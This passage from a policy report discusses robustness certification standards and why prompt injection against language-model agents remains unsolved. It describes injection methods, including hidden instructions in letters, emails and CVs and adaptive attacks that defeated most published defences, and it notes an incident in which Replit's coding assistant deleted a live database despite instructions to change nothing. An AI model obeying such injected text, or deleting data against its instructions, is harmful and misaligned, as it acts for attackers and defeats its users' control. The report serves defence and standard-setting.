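In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues make the case for certification. They accept that norm bounds leave out many attacks but regard robustness within them as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and that if a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Researchers can also build on norm bounds to cover other attacks. For rotations, for instance,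 they can bound the angle instead of the pixels.

The central claim for certificates is that they end the cycle in which attackers break each new defense. A version of this claim has been proved for whole test sets, where certified accuracy on unaltered inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the norm bound. The proof assumes that inputs from different classes lie at least twice the bound apart, and that a change within the bound never alters the true class. The result also covers only inputs from the same source as the test set, so accuracy certified on one hospital's slides may not hold at another hospital.

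Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a constant classifier that calls every slide healthy would get no credit for the cancerous ones and does not refute this result. The objection does apply to a certificate for a single new slide whose true class is still unknown. Even then, if the attacker has stayed within the bound, a certificate for the altered slide means that the original would have received the same prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this too. The two sides still dispute whether real attackers stay within the bound and whether users will understand that condition. The evidence from Ghiasi and colleagues favours the critics on the first question, but neither side reports a user study on the second.

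Both sides agree that the use of certified defences lags behind the research. Mangal and colleagues concede that few organisations have adopted them, and Cullen and colleagues describe the available software as far from ready for deployment.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 already standardises

An international standard on such proofs already exists. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), prepared with the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It describes three steps: define a mathematical model of the system, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

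A certified radius expresses a model's stability. For this property, the standard requires the user to define the input range, the output range and the expected behaviour, but the clause sets no radius or pass mark. It allows comparisons between models only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and proves the same objective. ISO/IEC also warns that a proof about one test sample does not extend to others, and describes the use of formal methods on neural networks as an active field of research.

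prEN 18282 could refer to this method without inventing its own, but somebody would still have to choose the distance, the radius and the share of inputs to certify.

### What a required radius would secure

Suppose a standard required the hospital's system to classify correctly and certify 60 per cent of test slides at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. None of the researchers propose such a clause, but their results indicate what it would achieve. The test would be about as repeatable as one that uses a fixed list of attacks. Its result would last longer because no attack discovered later could, within that radius, push accuracy on similar slides below the certified figure, apart from a small statistical margin.

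The clause would not protect the hospital against the sticker, a rotated slide or even a one-step change to every value. It also would not address manipulated training data, which Article 15(5) also covers. A larger required radius would not necessarily make the system better. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lifts certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 0 to 24 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered images falls from 74.4 to 56.0 per cent. A provider that had to meet a target at radius 2.0 would choose σ = 1.0, and the system would be less accurate for ordinary patients, as with adversarial training.

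A provider could reasonably report certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy and the results of adaptive attacks, stating the distance and radius each time. This works for images because small changes to pixel values usually don't change what an image means. No comparable bound exists for the text that language models process.

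## Why prompt injection remains unsolved

Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises referral letters. A doctor tells it to forget its instructions and write the summary as a limerick. If the assistant complies, the doctor has carried out a direct prompt injection, in which the person using the model types instructions that divert it from its intended use. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts the instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. For example, a clinic might add the request for a limerick in white text at the foot of a letter, so that a doctor who asks for an ordinary summary gets a limerick instead.

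A prompt injection that only makes an assistant write a limerick does no harm, but many assistants are now agents that can also send email, edit files or make payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

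### One stream of text

Database programmers have solved a similar problem, as HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* points out. When a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could write part of the command. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command and the text separately, and the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents and tool responses as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with no separate channel for instructions. It computes each new token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the markers are tokens too, and the training only reduces the chance that the model will follow injected text.

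No one can tell from the words alone whether text is information or an instruction. When a letter to a doctor says "Please repeat the blood test", the sentence is information if the doctor has asked an agent to summarize the letter, but an instruction if the doctor has asked the agent to arrange whatever the letter requests.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

For an image classifier, a researcher can state the attacker's limits simply, such as changing each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and then count the classifier's errors. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr broke many of the defences proposed for image classifiers.

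Injected text, unlike an altered image, doesn't have to resemble an original. It can be of any length, look harmless, or steer the model gradually over several turns. The attacker's goal is clearer than in a jailbreak, where users try to get harmful content out of a model against its developer's wishes. A tester can check whether an unauthorised email went out, whereas people disagree about what counts as harmful. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal is clearer in their discussion of prompt injection, although their summary table lists defining success as one of its difficulties.

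Prompt injection is hard to solve partly because strong attacks are hard to find automatically. Text changes in whole tokens, so gradients give poor guidance, and people still found stronger attacks by hand than programs did. Without a strong attack to run during training, developers of language models mostly train against injections they already know. Robustness certificates are no substitute because they require a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, and prompt injection has no such limit.

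A fair evaluation needs a working agent with realistic tools and tasks. Because that is expensive, many studies simulate the agent's environment and use another language model to grade the outcome, although attackers can fool that model too. Testers also have to measure how useful the agent remains, because an agent that refuses every request would resist every attack but be useless. Companies also update their models without notice, so earlier results may be impossible to reproduce.

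Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, and that greater difficulty comes with that change. Researchers could have studied simplified text attacks, such as those with a fixed-length prefix, but chose not to. Rando and colleagues recommend returning to small, formally defined problems for work that aims at scientific understanding, but accept more loosely defined problems for work that exposes real vulnerabilities.

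A rule that ignores context is little help against prompt injection, because whether a model should send an email depends on who asked for it. Some people consider jailbreaks an easier problem than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Critics reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent questions.

A more practical view is that layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough to be acceptable. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but warn that systems that are complex and kept secret are hard to test. They also argue that newer models are harder to attack mostly in the average case, with little improvement in the worst case.

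### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues went looking for that worst case in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. They chose twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material, for example by repeating the user's request after it.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on known attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
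- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a hidden check, such as a key that the model must repeat.

Ten of the twelve address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks.

The attacks came from four families, which all repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. The first used gradients, and the second used reinforcement learning to update an attacking model according to how well its texts worked. In the third, a search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth relied on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

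Most defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had let through as few as 1 per cent of static attacks, but the search attack succeeded against them more than 95 per cent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Successful injections often presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, or imitated messages from the system's operator.

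The results varied with the underlying model. The table gives percentages from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle email, calendars and files. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 75 |
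| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 39 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 39 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 72 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 59 | 56 |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0 | 89 | 58 | 71 |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. The undefended model would therefore have passed a standard based on that attack, although the search attack beat it in 75 per cent of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also raise the lower figures in the last column, but they did not test this. PIGuard resisted attack best on Gemini, but it caused nearly half the ordinary tasks to fail.

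The MELON defence is weaker when attackers know how it works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused them. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of this check. When the attacker knew the design and could make the injected instructions apply only in the first run, success rose to 95 per cent, an increase that testers unaware of the defence would have missed.

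On the 29 scenarios that both the search attack and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human participants collectively in 100 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario on which the search had a single run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have also improved since then, as *Claudini* shows.

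The contest also shows that the term "attack success rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of individual submissions that succeeded, which against MELON was between 0 and 2.4 per cent, depending on the model. It can also mean the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, which was 100 per cent. The same system would therefore pass or fail a 5 per cent cap depending on which measure the standard used.

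### Results for 2026 models

Models released since then do much better on published tests. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes, among others. In September 2026, a single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the earlier Fable 5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent for Fable 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

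This is real progress, but the benchmark's attacks are static. Gray Swan took them from public contests against other models and kept those that transferred well. Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse when contestants have tailored attacks to them, and it excludes such models to keep the comparison fair. The 1.0 per cent is therefore not an upper limit on how often an attacker could succeed by studying Fable 5.1 itself. Other safeguards may also explain part of the result, since a safety classifier sometimes handed the request to an older model, as it would for ordinary users.

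Even a 0.1 per cent success rate matters when an attacker can target many agents. If that rate held for an email telling agents to forward their users' messages, and the email went to a thousand inboxes, about one agent would comply.

Robustness also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. A single score for the model would hide this difference, and so would a test that stopped after one attempt.

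### Few recorded incidents

Prompt injection has few known victims despite these success rates in testing. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it came first for the third time in the August 2026 ranking by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, but would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. The ranking gave 75 per cent of the weight to a community vote, according to HackerDNA. The incident data came from 7,714 entries in public vulnerability databases, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

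OWASP says fewer clean cases reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. That is plausible, but the count would look the same if few attackers had tried or if victims had not noticed. Researchers keep finding the weaknesses. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a report a day on vulnerable AI tools, and *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules among them. These demonstrations don't show how often criminals use such flaws.

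Agents may have a worse record than language model applications in general. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) attributes most security failures in deployed agents to prompt injection. It also describes a 2025 incident, involving no attacker, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. An attacker could have used the same permissions through prompt injection, so limiting those permissions would have helped in both situations.

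### Protection outside the model

According to Coker, OWASP similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go.

A simple defence is to check the output with ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, one with no defence, of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot's instructions contained three secrets, including a database access code. An automated attacker sent ten direct injections per round and learned from the replies. The five single defences that relied at least partly on a model all reached near-complete disclosure, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. None of them had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have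 made them look much better.

The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks with the filter in place, either alone or with the other defences. (The study describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.) With every defence except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret.

The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it appears. The program that counted leaks looked for the same strings that the filter blocked, so it was unlikely to find a leak that the filter had missed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the program and the filter miss a secret that the model rewords, encodes or spells out letter by letter. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which their paper recommends. Keeping secrets out of the prompt, as they also advise, is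 safer than filtering because a model cannot reveal a password it has never received.

Checks on agents have to cover actions as well as words. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user then sees what would be sent and has to confirm it, or the system blocks the transfer.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which brings something like the parameterised query to agents. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

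Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter and email the summary to a colleague. The plan has three steps (read, summarise, send), and the colleague's address comes from the hospital's directory. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send patient files elsewhere, the assistant won't send them, because the plan was complete before any model read the letter. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker. This guarantee depends on the software and its rules being correct, but not on the model that reads the letter resisting the instruction. The letter can still distort the summary, since the summary is based on it.

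Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and two similar designs out of their tests because their attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. Their twelve successes therefore don't show that every defence fails. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. If the doctor says "arrange whatever this letter asks for", no model can write the full plan without reading the letter. Five of the researchers also helped to develop CaMeL, so their view of its guarantee is not independent, but the team does suggest a harder test, on tasks where the next step depends partly on the untrusted text.

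### Design requirements and Article 15

Several of these protections could become requirements on system design, although none of these researchers drafts clauses for a European standard. A standard could require that untrusted text cannot determine which tools an agent calls, and that the agent has only the permissions its task needs. It could also require that passwords stay out of the model's input and that ordinary software enforce spending limits or ask a person to confirm a transfer of data. An auditor could check these properties by reading the code and attempting forbidden tool calls, without estimating how often injections succeed. A requirement to use a filter model or a particular prompt would not provide this assurance, because its effect depends on how a model responds to unseen text.

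Article 15(5) leaves room for design requirements, but its list of attacks suits agents badly. The list does not name prompt injection, and the nearest item, adversarial examples or model evasion, concerns mistakes. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may have understood the text correctly but acted for the wrong person. The item on confidentiality covers stolen messages but not deleted files.

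The general duty that precedes the list, resilience against unauthorised third parties, fits indirect injection better. It is less clear whether the duty covers direct injection by a doctor authorised to use the system. Since the duty applies to the whole system, limits on permissions and tools could count as technical solutions even though they leave the model unchanged.

Design requirements would help least where the system's task is to judge the untrusted text. For instance, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank the CV first. A design like CaMeL could stop the CV from triggering an email or deleting a rival's application, but it could not isolate the ranking from the CV, because the ranking is supposed to depend on it. The employer could strip out hidden text and have a person review the results, but would otherwise depend on the model's resistance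 to the instruction.
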